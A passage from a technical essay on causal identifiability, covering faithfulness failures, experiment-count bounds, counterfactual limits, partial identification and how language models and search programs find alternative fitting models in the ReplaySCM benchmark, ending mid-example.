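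The theorem requires every variable to be left unset in at least one experiment. Hauser and Bühlmann illustrate the reason with two variables. If the only data come from an experiment that sets X1, then "X2 causes X1" and "neither causes the other" predict the same results, because setting X1 removes any arrow into it. Adding observational data, or an experiment on X2, would distinguish the two structures.

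### Why exact copying defeats many discovery methods

The two houses are not equivalent under the Verma–Pearl test, because the first has a line between A and C where the second has one between B and C. Unlimited observation should therefore be able to tell them apart, and it would if the lamps were slightly unreliable.

Suppose that each lamp independently does the opposite of what its rule says one time in ten. Lamp B then lights by mistake in a tenth of the rows where the switch is off. In the first house, lamp C is on in 10% of these mistaken rows, because it responds only to the switch. In the second house, it is on in 90% of them, because it responds to lamp B. Each of these mistakes has the same effect as the experiment do(B=1), so with enough rows, observation alone can tell the two houses apart. If the lamps never fail, these rows never occur and observation cannot separate the houses.

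This does not contradict the theorem. Two graphs are Markov equivalent when they allow the same set of distributions. The graphs of the two houses allow different sets, but the distribution produced by perfect copying belongs to both.

The assumption that excludes such cases is called faithfulness. Heinze-Deml, Maathuis and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Structure Learning*, explain it as the converse of a property that causal models have when their noise terms are independent. The property is that if a graph implies two variables are independent, possibly only once we know certain others, then they are independent in the data. Faithfulness adds that the data contain no other independences. In the first house, the graph implies that B and C are independent once we know A. But with perfect copying, A and C are also independent once we know B, because B determines both. The graph does not imply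 this second independence, so faithfulness fails.

The effect on a standard method can be drastic. The PC algorithm, which Heinze-Deml and colleagues also describe, begins with a line between every pair of variables. It deletes a line whenever it finds that the two variables are independent, either outright or given some of their current neighbors. In the first house no pair is independent outright, so the algorithm goes on to tests that hold one neighbor fixed. If it takes the pairs in alphabetical order, it proceeds as follows:

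1. A and B are independent given C, so it deletes the line between them.
2. A and C are independent given B, so it deletes that line too.
3. B and C would be independent given A, but A is no longer a neighbor of either, so the algorithm does not run this test and keeps the line.

The output connects the two lamps to each other and leaves the switch unconnected. Every line is wrong, even though the algorithm had perfect data and made no test errors. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) illustrates the general problem with a chain X → Y → Z in which X completely determines Y, and notes that the PC algorithm is not sound with such relations.

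With perfect copying, four models remain even when the causal order is known to be A, B, C. If faithfulness held, observational data and the order would together identify the graph. Markov equivalent graphs have the same skeleton, and the order fixes the direction of every edge, so at most one graph in each equivalence class fits the order. Perfect copying violates faithfulness, so the data do not narrow the candidates to a single equivalence class.

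Copying is only one way faithfulness can fail. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists deterministic relations, xor-type connections and effects that cancel along different paths. For example, the xor of two fair coins is independent of each coin taken alone, even though both coins cause it. According to the paper, a form of the faithfulness assumption underlies both the PC algorithm and GES, a method that searches for the graph with the best statistical score.

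The supplied model in the Alternative-SCM problem has all three features. Its mechanisms contain no noise, X6 is an xor, and the effect of X3 on X6 through X1 exactly cancels its effect through X2. With no intervention, X6 and X7 are always 0. A constant is independent of everything, so tests for statistical dependence would give no evidence of an arrow into either variable.

Real measurements can also be near-copies of each other. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) gives the example of readings from neighboring grid points in Earth science, which can be nearly indistinguishable. The informative rows, where the near-copies differ, are rare. If each lamp failed once in a thousand times, an observer would need thousands of rows to see a few cases in which lamp B disagreed with the switch.

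Adding interventions does not remove the need to assume faithfulness. Hauser and Bühlmann also assume that every combination of values has a positive probability, which is false when one variable copies another, but they conjecture that their definition and main theorem hold without this condition. Their follow-up, *Jointly interventional and observational data* (2013), guarantees that the right class can be recovered from data when the observational distribution and all the interventional ones are faithful.

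The program that combines bnlearn with an exact search for rules is less exposed to this problem. Batzoglou uses the graphs from bnlearn only to suggest parents, and the program can try other sets if no exact rule fits those. This helps explain how it fitted the training worlds in nearly every problem despite the lack of noise. The arrows can still be wrong, because the program accepts the first model that fits.

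### How many experiments identify a graph

If faithfulness holds, few experiments are enough to find every arrow among N variables. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) calculate how many in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*. Each experiment randomizes some of the variables, giving them random values that depend on nothing else in the system.

Consider any two variables, V and W. An experiment that randomizes only V shows whether V directly causes W, but it cannot show whether W causes V, because randomizing V removes any arrow from W to V. An experiment that randomizes neither shows whether there is an arrow between them, though not always its direction. An experiment that randomizes both shows nothing about the pair. In the worst case, a researcher therefore needs one experiment that randomizes only V and another that randomizes either only W or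 neither to determine whether there is an arrow between them and which way it points.

An experiment that randomizes many variables at once can test many pairs together. Eight variables, for example, can be labeled 000 to 111 in binary. The first experiment randomizes all the variables whose first digit is 1, the second uses the second digit, and the third uses the third. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so for every pair some experiment randomizes exactly one member. (The same reasoning showed that n software settings need at least log2 n tests.) A final round without any intervention is also necessary, because all three experiments randomize variable 111 and therefore cut every arrow into it. With seven variables, the label 111 can be left out, and three experiments are enough.

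The bounds depend on how many variables an experiment may randomize:

| Variables randomized at once | Experiments needed in the worst case | For 64 variables |
|---|---|---|
| one | N − 1 | 63 |
| at most k, where k is less than N/2 | (N/k − 1) + (N/2k) · log2 k | 19 if k = 8 |
| any number | log2 N + 1, rounded down | 7 |

The worst case is a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables, because it has no v-structures from which to infer the arrows' directions. For single-variable experiments, choosing each one based on earlier results does not reduce the number needed in the worst case. An easier graph may need fewer experiments.

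Using the fewest experiments requires randomizing many variables at once. To finish in seven experiments with 64 variables, a researcher must randomize 32 of them independently in the same experiment. Eberhardt and colleagues mention studies that suppress several genes at once, but point out that suppressing a gene is not the same as randomizing its activity.

All three bounds also assume no unmeasured common causes, no feedback and no bias in which cases enter the sample. They assume that each experiment reveals the exact independences in the population, which in practice requires unlimited data, and that those independences match the graph, which is the faithfulness assumption again.

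The first house shows what happens without that last condition. For three variables, the single-variable bound is two experiments, and under the stated assumptions any two of the variables are enough. Suppose a researcher randomizes the switch and then lamp B. The results fit the first house, but they also fit a third house in which lamp C copies the switch and lamp B copies lamp C. In both houses, all three values agree when the researcher randomizes the switch, and lamp C follows the switch when the researcher randomizes lamp B. Randomizing the two lamps instead, one at a time, would have distinguished the two houses.

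These bounds do not apply to ReplaySCM, because its training worlds are short tables, many of their interventions hold a variable at one value, and the mechanisms have no noise. If the bounds did apply, the 8 to 11 training worlds in a problem would seem more than enough, since a problem has 6 to 10 variables and the bounds would be 5 to 9 experiments with single targets and 3 or 4 with unlimited targets. Even then, they would guarantee only the arrows, not the rules.

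### Circuits with the same neurons and different connections

Researchers who try to explain neural networks face a related ambiguity. They look for circuits, which are subsets of a network's neurons and connections that account for a particular behavior. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares candidate circuits in a tiny network that computes xor.

The test in the post resembles activation patching. It runs the network on two different inputs and copies values from one run into the other, treating a candidate circuit as one block and the rest of the network as its environment. Two scores measure whether the circuit's values are enough to restore the original output and whether replacing them destroys it. Two more measure the effect of copying the environment's values instead.

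Several circuits had perfect results on the first two scores, but a single set of neurons, labeled 34, did best on the other two scores. That comparison used only one version of each set, the one with the most complete connections. In the post's later comparison, versions of set 34 with different connections all scored the same on the four possible true-or-false inputs.

This tie may not mean that the versions compute the same thing. The test moves the values of neurons, and all versions of set 34 contain the same neurons. If it moves those values without regard to the connections inside the circuit, the versions must tie even if they would compute different things when run on their own. The test then could not detect differences in the connections, but an experiment that cut individual connections might still tell the versions apart. The post suggests that methods based on neurons' values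 may have reached their limit here, and proposes studying the network's weights, the numerical strengths of its connections.

The ambiguity in a neural network also differs from the one in the two houses. The wiring of a house may be unknown, but anyone with access to the network can read every connection. It is still unclear which connections belong in an explanation of the behavior, and there may be no single correct answer. Faithfulness fails in both cases, which is one reason both are difficult. In a neural network it fails because, as *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* notes, the layer below completely determines each neuron's value.

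## What complete intervention data would settle, and what it would not

Each wrong model described above fit the training data because the data lacked an experiment that would have ruled it out. GPT-5.4's rule for X5 would have failed on a training row with all four parents at 0, and its rival rule for X6 would have failed under an intervention that set X7 to 1. In the class of models that ReplaySCM uses, every wrong model would fail at least one possible experiment. The proof is short and shows which assumptions this result depends on.

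### Setting every variable but one

Suppose two models have the same variables and the same roots but give some non-root variable V different rules. Each rule can be treated as a function of all the other variables, even if some of them make no difference to it. (V never appears in its own rule, because the models are acyclic.) If the two functions differ, at least one combination of inputs makes one give 0 and the other give 1. Setting every variable except V to that combination switches off every other mechanism, so V's value depends only on its own rule and the chosen inputs. The models then predict different values for V, and if one of them is the generating model, the result refutes the other.

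A finite list of experiments is therefore enough to identify the model. For each non-root variable, the experimenter tries every combination of values for all the other variables. With ten variables, three of them known roots, each of the seven non-roots requires 2^9 = 512 settings of the other nine, for a total of 7 × 512 = 3,584 rows. These rows contain the complete truth table of every mechanism, so the solver can read off the model without searching.

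The proof does not require faithfulness. In the example of the switch and two lamps, the PC algorithm went wrong because the copying was perfect, so the switch and the lamps never differed on their own. An experimenter can set them separately, so the full list of 8 rows includes some where switch A and lamp B are set to opposite values, and those rows show which of them lamp C copies.

Prior knowledge reduces the number of rows needed. A solver who knows the causal order has to vary only the variables that come before V, which takes 8 rows for the first non-root variable and 512 for the last, or 1,016 for all the non-root variables together. If the solver knows instead that no mechanism has more than four parents, 1,792 rows are enough, 256 for each non-root variable. Any two candidate mechanisms for V then depend on at most eight of the nine other variables between them. The 256 settings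 with an even number of 1s include every combination of values for any eight variables, so two different mechanisms must disagree on at least one of those settings.

ReplaySCM's training worlds fall far short of complete intervention data. Their interventions set at most four variables at once, and Batzoglou does not claim that they identify the generating model uniquely. The proof shows that any ambiguity left in such a problem comes from missing evidence, and that some possible experiment would remove it.

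The roots have to be known because a claim that a variable is a root cannot be tested against the rows. A model that wrongly lists V as a root copies V's values from the table, so it never makes a prediction about V that could fail. A model that wrongly gives a true root a rule can also fit the rows. If the root appears once under each of the 512 settings of the other variables, its values define a rule that assigns one value to each setting. Repeating the settings reveals the mistake only if the root happens to take a different value the second time.

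Apart from known roots, the proof has three main premises. There is no noise, so one row is enough to determine one output. There are no hidden variables, so the experimenter can control every input to a rule. And the experimenter can set any variable, in any combination with the others.

### The same trial results from different people

Noise requires the experimenter to collect more rows, but it also causes a problem that no number of rows can solve. *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (Gilligan-Lee, Yīng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two abstract variables. Here, X is 1 if a patient takes a drug, and Y is 1 if the patient recovers.

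In one population, half of the patients recover (Y) if they take the drug (X) and stay ill if they don't. The other half do the opposite. In a second population, half of the patients always recover and half always stay ill, whether or not they take the drug.

| Population | Recover under do(X=0) | Recover under do(X=1) | Of those who stayed ill without the drug, share who would also have stayed ill with it |
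|---|---|---|---|
| half copy, half reverse | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| half always ill, half always recover | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A randomized trial of any size gives the same results in both populations, but they differ in what the drug would have done for a patient who went without it and stayed ill. In the first population, this patient must be a copier and the drug would have worked, while in the second, the patient belongs to the half who never recover.

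There are four possible rules from X to Y (copy, reverse, always 0, always 1), and a model specifies what share of the population follows each. The shares add up to 1, which leaves three unknown numbers. The trial measures only two numbers, the recovery rate with the drug and the rate without it, so different models can fit the same results.

The missing number describes how a person's outcome with the drug relates to the same person's outcome without it. No trial can measure this directly, because no trial can both give and withhold the drug from one person on the same occasion. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2022, *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem*). ReplaySCM avoids it because the roots account for everything that distinguishes one case from another, so an experimenter who sets the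 roots to the same values and changes only the intervention is in effect running the same individual twice.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues found a way to get the third number, but it works only if X and Y are encoded in quantum systems, so it can't be used on patients. Preparing X in a superposition of its two values gives one more equation, which is enough to determine all four shares.

### The causal hierarchy

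Questions about what would have happened to a particular individual are called counterfactual. Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) places them at the top of a three-layer hierarchy. The bottom layer contains questions about association, such as whether customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The middle layer contains questions about intervention, such as what will happen if a shop doubles the price of a product. Answers to every counterfactual question would also answer all questions in the two layers below.

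In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove that for almost every causal model, there is another model with the same observational distribution but a different result for some intervention. There is also one that gives the same results for every intervention but a different answer to some counterfactual question. "Almost every" means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, so if someone drew a model's probabilities at random from a continuous distribution, the chance of getting an exception would be zero.

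The theorem allows exceptions, and ReplaySCM's models are among them. In these models, every intervention has only one possible result, so nothing remains unknown about how an individual's outcomes under different interventions are related, and the interventions determine the counterfactuals. The lower step, from observations to interventions, has no exceptions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains that the observational distribution never determines every interventional one unless the researcher makes assumptions. In the same paper, Ibeling and Icard prove a version of the theorem in which the exceptions are negligible in a topological sense, forming a meager set.

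The theorem shows that at least one higher question is open, not that all of them are, and it applies only to a researcher who makes no assumptions about the model. If the causal graph is known and there are no hidden common causes, observational data determine the effects of interventions, as long as every relevant combination of values occurs. Gresele and colleagues point out that counterfactual questions usually remain open even then.

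### Perfect prediction without counterfactuals

The same limit applies to world models, programs that learn to predict the results of actions. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that perfect predictions under every action do not identify individual counterfactuals. Its running example is a boat that chooses a heading while a hidden current pushes it. Afterward, the boat's operator may want to know where it would have ended up on another heading in the same current, which would help distinguish a bad decision from bad luck.

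The proof compares two systems, each with two possible actions. Let U be a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. In both systems the first action produces the outcome U. The second action produces U in one system and 1 − U in the other. Either action gives outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both systems, so even infinite data cannot distinguish the systems. But if the first action produced 0.9, the second would have produced 0.9 in one system and 0.1 in the other.

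Always answering 0.5 gives a mean squared error of 1/12, and no method can guarantee a lower error across both systems. Someone who had not seen the outcome of the first action would have the same error.

The proof also covers generative models that produce outcomes by transforming random noise. With such a model, a user can work out which noise value would give the observed outcome, then feed it back in under a different action to get a counterfactual answer. But someone can relabel the noise separately for each action, which changes the counterfactual answers without changing any prediction that the data could test.

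We can estimate the counterfactual by making an assumption about how the hidden disturbance acts. If the current pushes the boat by the same amount whatever its heading, the counterfactual position is the observed position plus the predicted change in position from switching headings. Many physical systems approximately satisfy this assumption over short times. On four simulated systems, this correction raised the share of variance explained in the true counterfactual outcomes from 38–46% to 86–96%. It failed when the disturbance scaled the command, as a worn motor would. For a simulated robot hand with such a fault, the corrected predictions were worse than always predicting the average.

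Ordinary data cannot confirm the assumption, because the two systems in the proof produce identical data and the assumption holds only in the first.

### Hidden variables, small samples and impossible experiments

Suppose the porch lamp also depends on a fuse that nobody knows about, so the model leaves it out and the experimenter can't deliberately vary it. If the fuse sometimes blows during the experiments, rows with identical settings will give different results, and the experimenter will know that something is missing. If it never blows during the experiments, a model without a fuse will fit every row but fail if the fuse blows later.

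Sampling error is less serious because more data reduce it. When outcomes are noisy, the experimenter has to estimate how often each one occurs under each setting. If the true rate is 50%, the estimate is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction with a hundred cases, and by about one with ten thousand. In the drug trial, even exact rates would not distinguish the two populations.

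Some interventions are impossible, unethical or too expensive. If nobody could set X7, no experiment could distinguish the supplied model from GPT-5.4's rival with X6 := X7, since the two differ only when someone sets X7. The difference might not matter in practice, because the models would agree about every intervention that anyone could carry out. In other cases, an experiment on a more accessible variable can replace one that nobody can run. *Computational Identifiability* (Bynum, Ranganath and Cho, 2026) cites a theory of such surrogate experiments.

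### Reporting a range

When several models remain, a researcher can still report the range of answers that they allow. Statisticians call this partial identification.

Suppose that in a large randomized trial 80% of patients recover with a drug and 40% recover without it. Of those who took the drug and recovered, how many would have stayed ill without it? The answer depends on c, the share of all patients who would recover either way. Write r1 for the recovery rate with the drug and r0 for the rate without it. Rovai (2026), in *WorldKernel*, states the limits, which follow from a classical result in probability:

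max(0, r0 + r1 − 1) ≤ c ≤ min(r0, r1)

The share of patients who would recover with or without the drug, c, is at most 40%, because only 40% recover without it. It is at least 20%, because the 80% who recover with the drug and the 40% who recover without it must overlap by at least 20% of patients. Among those who took the drug and recovered, the share who needed it is (r1 − c)/r1, where r1 is the 80% recovery rate with the drug, so this share lies between 50% and 75%. A larger trial would measure the two recovery rates more precisely, but it would not bring these limits together.

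How much remains open depends on the recovery rates, because the range for c is as wide as the smallest of r0, r1, 1 − r0 and 1 − r1. In the copy-or-reverse example all four are 50%, and the share who needed the drug can be anything from 0% to 100%. If either recovery rate is exactly 0% or 100%, c has only one possible value. This is why models without noise leave no counterfactual question open. Such models are rare among all possible ones because a rate drawn at random has no chance of being exactly 0% or 100%.

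The range narrows if we assume that the drug never prevents a recovery. Everyone who would recover without the drug would then also recover with it, so c is 40% and the answer is exactly 50%. The assumption that a lamp never makes a porch darker removed the rival rule for Bright in the same way. A trial could refute the assumption about the drug by finding more recoveries without the drug than with it, but these results cannot confirm the assumption.

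Measuring another variable can help too. Gresele and colleagues study what happens when separate datasets each cover a different cause of the same outcome. Suppose the drug trial finds 50% recovery in both groups, and a second study, of different patients, finds that everyone with a certain gene recovers and nobody without it does. Suppose also that patients in the second study took the drug or not independently of their genes, and the study did not record who took it. If the drug had changed the outcome for any group of these patients, the gene could not have predicted recovery perfectly. Together the studies rule out the population that copies and reverses, although neither study measured the gene and the drug in the same patient.

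In a ReplaySCM problem the range is simpler because every value is 0 or 1, so either the remaining models all agree on a value or both values are possible. For X5, a careful solver could have reported the outputs that the training rows determine and marked the others as unknown. But the benchmark requires a single complete model, so even a solver that reasons perfectly may have to guess.

### Identifiability as the result of a search

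In the usual sense, a question is identifiable if the data leave only one possible answer. Bynum and colleagues propose a second notion, computational identifiability, which depends on whether a search finds a method that answers the question well enough.

The researcher first chooses a probability distribution over causal models, called a prior, and a set of candidate methods for estimating the answer from data. The question counts as identifiable if at least one method in the set gives an answer within a margin ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. In the main experiments, Bynum and colleagues draw many models from the prior, simulate a dataset from each and compute the true answer. They train a neural network to predict the answers from the datasets, then count how often its predictions fall within ε of the truth on new datasets.

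This lets us study a sample of a hundred cases, or a mixture of observational and experimental data that existing theorems do not cover. In one experiment, a hidden cause affected both the treatment and the outcome. Adding interventional data to observational data improved the estimates, especially when the hidden cause was strong. But interventional data alone gave worse estimates than observational data alone, because the treatment values the experimenters set did not match those in the population of interest.

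In another experiment, a simulated treatment works differently in different people, depending on a variable that the network doesn't see. From 100 cases, the network learned to estimate the average effect for people with given observed characteristics, whatever mixture of data it received. It learned to estimate individual effects only when the data included counterfactual pairs, which show the same simulated person with and without the treatment. Interventional pairs, in which the second case had the same observed characteristics but a new value of the hidden variable, did not help, as the copy-or-reverse example would suggest.

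ReplaySCM's results can also be read in these terms, with the program that generates the problems as the prior. bnlearn combined with an exact rule search got every held-out world right in about 60% of the Ordered problems, so the probability that the held-out results are identifiable in this sense, with no error allowed, is at least roughly 60%. A better solving method might raise that figure on the same training worlds.

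A positive verdict is only as reliable as the prior, because the real system may be unlike the simulated ones. A negative verdict is weaker still, because when a search finds no good method, the data may be insufficient or the search may have been poor. On one task with counterfactual pairs, one network architecture explained 47% of the variance in individual effects and another explained 89% from the same kind of data. Increasing the datasets from 100 cases to 1,000 sometimes made the estimates of individual effects substantially worse, although the larger datasets contained more information. Similarly, a search that finds no surviving alternatives may have missed some.

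## Alternatives that have been found and alternatives that exist

Known alternatives are those a solver has produced, but undiscovered ones may also fit the same training worlds. ReplaySCM allows a rough comparison of the two groups because its solvers produced many alternatives by accident and were explicitly asked for them in a separate task.

### The version space

In the 1970s the computer scientist Tom Mitchell introduced the term version space for the set of all hypotheses in a chosen class that fit the examples so far. For a class of models H and a set of training worlds W,

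version space = {M in H : M fits every world in W}

After the first two porch worlds, the version space for Bright contained two rules, and do(Lamp=1) reduced it to one. New worlds can only shrink the version space. If the data contain no noise and H includes the generating model, that model always stays in it. Every other member that behaves differently is a surviving alternative, and the discovered alternatives are the few that someone has produced. In the X5 problem, at least seven wrong rules fitted the training worlds. GPT-5.4's submission contained one of them and no evidence of the others.

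The size of the version space depends heavily on the class. In an Ordered problem with ten variables, the rule for the last variable may use any of the nine earlier ones, which have 512 combinations of values. Eleven worlds of 12 rows contain only 132 rows, so at least 380 combinations are missing and at least 2^380 rules fit. All of them are legal answers, because the benchmark restricts which variables a formula may mention but not how many. Most are absurd, such as a rule that differs from the true one only in one combination that never occurred. If the class allows at most four parents per variable, there are no more than 126 × 65,536 candidates, or about 8.3 million, and 132 varied rows could easily leave just one.

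Whether another model fits therefore depends on the class of models being considered. Among all legal answers to a ten-variable Ordered problem of this size, there is always another model that fits.

### When two models count as different

Two formulas can look different and express the same rule, so Batzoglou compares truth tables. Each variable's table includes only the parents that can change its value and gives the output for every combination of their values, including combinations that never occur in training. Two models are different if their tables differ for any variable. If they also have the same roots, some experiment that sets every variable but one would give different results in the two models.

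GPT-5.4's wrong rule for X5, for example, could also be written

X5 := (X3 or X6) and (X3 iff (X4 or (X6 iff X7)))

This formula has size 11 instead of 15, but its output is the same for all 16 combinations, so it would not count as a new alternative.

A count of alternatives can depend heavily on how hypotheses are compared. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can list every hypothesis that fits some data. Its true-or-false problems merge only simple rewrites, such as formulas with the inputs in a different order. One problem has two inputs and gives the output for one of their four combinations. Chen and colleagues count 40 hypotheses that fit. The other three outputs are undetermined, so only 2^3 = 8 different rules can fit, and the 40 must include many formulas for the same rule.

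An examiner can compare a submitted model with the generating model. A scientist who doesn't have the generating model can still compare two candidates with each other. If both fit every training intervention but their truth tables differ, at least one is wrong.

### Where ReplaySCM's alternatives came from

The known alternatives in ReplaySCM came from nine language models and two search programs. One program combines bnlearn with an exact rule fitter. The other, which Batzoglou calls symbolic exact search, tries sets of parents and formulas directly until it finds a complete model that fits.

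All of these solvers were used to answer the problem rather than to find alternatives. The symbolic search returns the first model it finds that fits. If that model is the right one, the run adds no alternatives to the known list, even if many exist.

The program that generates the problems does look for alternatives, mainly to choose worlds that rule them out and to measure how much ambiguity remains. All the searches have limits:

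| Search | What it looks for | Largest formula | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| generator, while building a problem | another rule for one variable | 8 | 50,000 states per formula size, 2.5 seconds per variable |
| generator, stronger check | another rule for one variable | 10 | 80,000 states per formula size, 4 seconds per variable |
| generator, paired check | linked changes to an earlier and a later rule | 9 | 5 alternatives per earlier variable, 120 seconds per problem |
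| symbolic exact search, last stage | any complete model that fits | 12 | 100,000 states, 256 candidates per variable |
| bnlearn with rule fitting, last stage | any complete model that fits | 13 | 6 parents per variable, 600 seconds per problem |

(The states are the steps that a program may examine before it gives up.)

The generating rules have sizes from 3 to 14, so one of size 14 is too long for all five searches unless it has a shorter equivalent. The limit of six parents also excludes every rule that depends on all nine earlier variables, so bnlearn with rule fitting cannot produce most of the 2^380 rules counted above.

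### Asking for a second model

GPT-5.4 produced its rival rule X6 := X7 in the Alternative-SCM task, where the solver is given one model that fits and has to find another. An item counts as a success only if the second model also fits and the solver's proposed experiment distinguishes it from the first.

The task has one item for each of the 100 shared problems, in an Ordered and a Hidden-order version. The table compares success on these items with how often the same language model, when it had to find a causal model itself, found one that fitted all the training worlds.

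| Language model | Ordered: found a model | Ordered: found a second model | Hidden-order: found a model | Hidden-order: found a second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 96% | 62% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 37% | 92% | 11% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 73% | 28% | 70% |
| Grok 4 | 31% | 89% | 15% | 87% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner (DeepSeek) | 1% | 3% | 0% | 3% |

With the order hidden, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a model for only 11 problems but a second model for 95, including 84 of the 89 it had failed to fit on its own.

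The second model is easier to find because the solver can keep almost all of the first. For one variable, it can change the output for a combination of parent values that never occurs in the rows where that variable is free, or replace one parent with another variable that fits those rows equally well. Nearly all successful answers changed a single rule. The task is therefore a good test of whether alternatives exist close to a known model, but not of whether a solver can find very different ones.

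Gemini 3.1 Pro was not just repeating its own earlier mistakes. Earlier runs had produced a known pair of fitting models for 71 of the items, and for 68 of these the known alternative came from another system. With the order hidden, Gemini succeeded on 63 of those 68. It also succeeded on all 29 items without a known pair, which Batzoglou calls open-ended.

Each success on the task establishes that two different models fit the same worlds, and at most one of them can match the generating model. Batzoglou does not, however, offer the task as independent proof that the problems are ambiguous. In the ordinary Ordered runs, no solver produced an alternative for 24 of the 100 shared problems. GPT-5.4 then succeeded on 96 of the Ordered items, so at least 20 of those 24 problems had an alternative that every solver had missed. With the order hidden, the ordinary runs produced no alternative for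 28 problems. Gemini then succeeded on 95 items, so at least 23 of those 28 had one.

The ordinary runs already suggested that the solvers had missed some ambiguous problems. Among the Ordered problems, language models had found alternatives in 62 and the search programs in 42, with 28 problems in common. The language models had thus found two-thirds of the ambiguous problems that the programs found. If they also found two-thirds of all the ambiguous problems, there would be about 93, but the solvers together had found only 76. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, from the share of marked animals in a second catch. The estimate assumes that the two kinds of solver succeed independently, and it will be too low if problems with many alternatives are easier for both. Here it was slightly too low, since the true number is at least 96.

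### From "nobody found one" to "none exists"

A researcher who has one fitting model and has searched in vain for another may conclude that the model is true. The argument needs three premises:

1. The true model belongs to the class under consideration.
2. The search covered the whole class.
3. If the class had contained another model that fits, the search would have produced it.

Coverage and success together imply that no other model in the class fits. To conclude that the remaining model is true, we must also assume that the class contains the true model. Philosophers of science have questioned each of these premises.

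**Does the class contain the truth?** In 1906 the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment cannot prove a theory by refuting its rival. His main example was Léon Foucault's comparison of the speed of light in air and in water. Light should travel faster in water than in air if Newton's particle theory is right, and slower if the wave theory is right. Foucault found that it travels slower. Duhem accepted this as evidence against the particle theory but denied that it proved the wave theory, because light might be something else. In geometry, refuting a statement proves its negation, but two physical theories are rarely each other's negations. Physicists later adopted an account on which light is neither Newton's stream of particles nor a classical wave.

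Duhem also pointed out that a theory makes predictions only when combined with other assumptions, such as that the apparatus works. In ReplaySCM, every intervention works perfectly. In a laboratory, a treatment might fail to silence its target gene. The true model's prediction could then be wrong, and a researcher who trusted the treatment would discard the model.

Bas van Fraassen raised a related objection in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). Scientists often accept the theory that best explains the evidence, but they can only choose among the theories they have thought of, so their choice may be "the best of a bad lot". To trust it, they need a reason to believe that the true theory is among those they considered. Peter Lipton replied that scientists use background theories to rank new ones, so if their rankings are reliable, those background theories must be largely true. Earlier scientists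 chose the background theories in the same way, so they must sometimes have considered theories close to the truth. This reply works only against someone who grants that the rankings are reliable, as van Fraassen did for the sake of argument.

ReplaySCM's examiner has the kind of reason van Fraassen asked for, because the generator built the true model from the permitted operators and visible variables, so the class of legal answers must contain it. Nobody has this assurance about a cell or an economy. If a porch has a fuse that no model mentions, even a complete search of models without fuses will miss the true one.

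A search for alternative models can miss some that exist. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), P. Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory without thinking of another that their evidence supported just as well and that later scientists accepted. One of his examples is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity, in which the parts of a parent's body shed tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs and form the same parts in the child. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that the parent's trait and the child's might be separate effects of inherited material they share. The two theories have the same structures as the two houses with lamps. In Darwin's theory, the parent's trait leads to the child's, as lamp B turns on lamp C. In the later theory, both traits have a common cause, as the lamps do when the switch feeds both.

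Michael Devitt has replied that scientific methods have improved, so the failures of earlier scientists are weaker evidence about present ones. Stanford answers that peer review and competition for grants may make today's scientists less willing to explore radical alternatives. Using many language models to search for alternatives raises a similar problem. The models learn from overlapping text and may share blind spots, so searches by nine models are not independent.

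Failing to find an alternative to a theory can be evidence for the theory, even though it doesn't prove it. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2015) formalize this as the no-alternatives argument. They treat the number of alternatives as unknown. A smaller number makes it more likely that scientists find none, and also more likely that the theory is correct. Failing to find an alternative therefore raises the probability that the theory is correct, provided that the failure bears on the theory only through the number of alternatives and that the difficulty of the problem is independent of that number.

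A simplified case shows how much it can raise it. Let p be the probability, before the search, that no alternative exists, and let m be the probability that the search misses every alternative when there are some. After a failed search, the probability that none exists is

p / (p + (1 − p) · m)

If the probability that no alternative exists is p = 50% before a search, and the search finds none, the probability rises to 91% when the search has a 10% chance of missing an existing alternative, but only to 56% when that chance is 80%. Finding none raises the probability whenever the chance of a miss, m, is below 1, but the increase may be very small.

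For example, GPT-5.4 found a second model for 96 of the 100 shared Ordered problems, so at most 4 have no alternative. The ordinary runs found no alternative for 24 problems, which must include any that really have none. When the ordinary runs fail on a problem, the probability that it has no alternative therefore rises from at most 4% to at most 4 in 24, or 17%. The failure is evidence that no alternative exists, but one probably does.

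Repeating a search reduces m only if each attempt has a reasonable chance of success. If one attempt produces a given alternative with probability q, then N independent attempts all miss it with probability (1 − q)^N. Fifty attempts would miss an alternative with q = 1% about 60% of the time, and one with q = 0.1% about 95% of the time. If the solver never produces a given alternative, more attempts will not help. Chen and colleagues use this formula to explain why language models can keep giving valid answers while covering few of the possibilities.

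*The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) defends the no-alternatives argument but concedes that it cannot be shown to give significant support by itself. The paper proposes combining it with a track record, so that a new theory deserves more confidence if earlier theories that seemed to have no alternatives went on to make successful predictions. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023), which discusses the approach in connection with the early universe, also requires at least two such arguments together. In the original Ordered problems, the track record counts against the no-alternatives argument, since at least 20 of the 24 failed searches had missed something.

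### Whether simplicity can choose

If several models fit, a researcher might choose the shortest. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) tells its human annotators to prefer the most concise hypothesis that explains the observations. ReplaySCM gives no credit for brevity, so its cases can show how short and long models perform under new interventions.

In the problem where GPT-5.4's model was shorter than the generating model, at size 18 against 28, most of the saving came from one rule. The true rule was

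X2 := X1 xor X4 xor (X4 and (X1 xor X4 xor X7))

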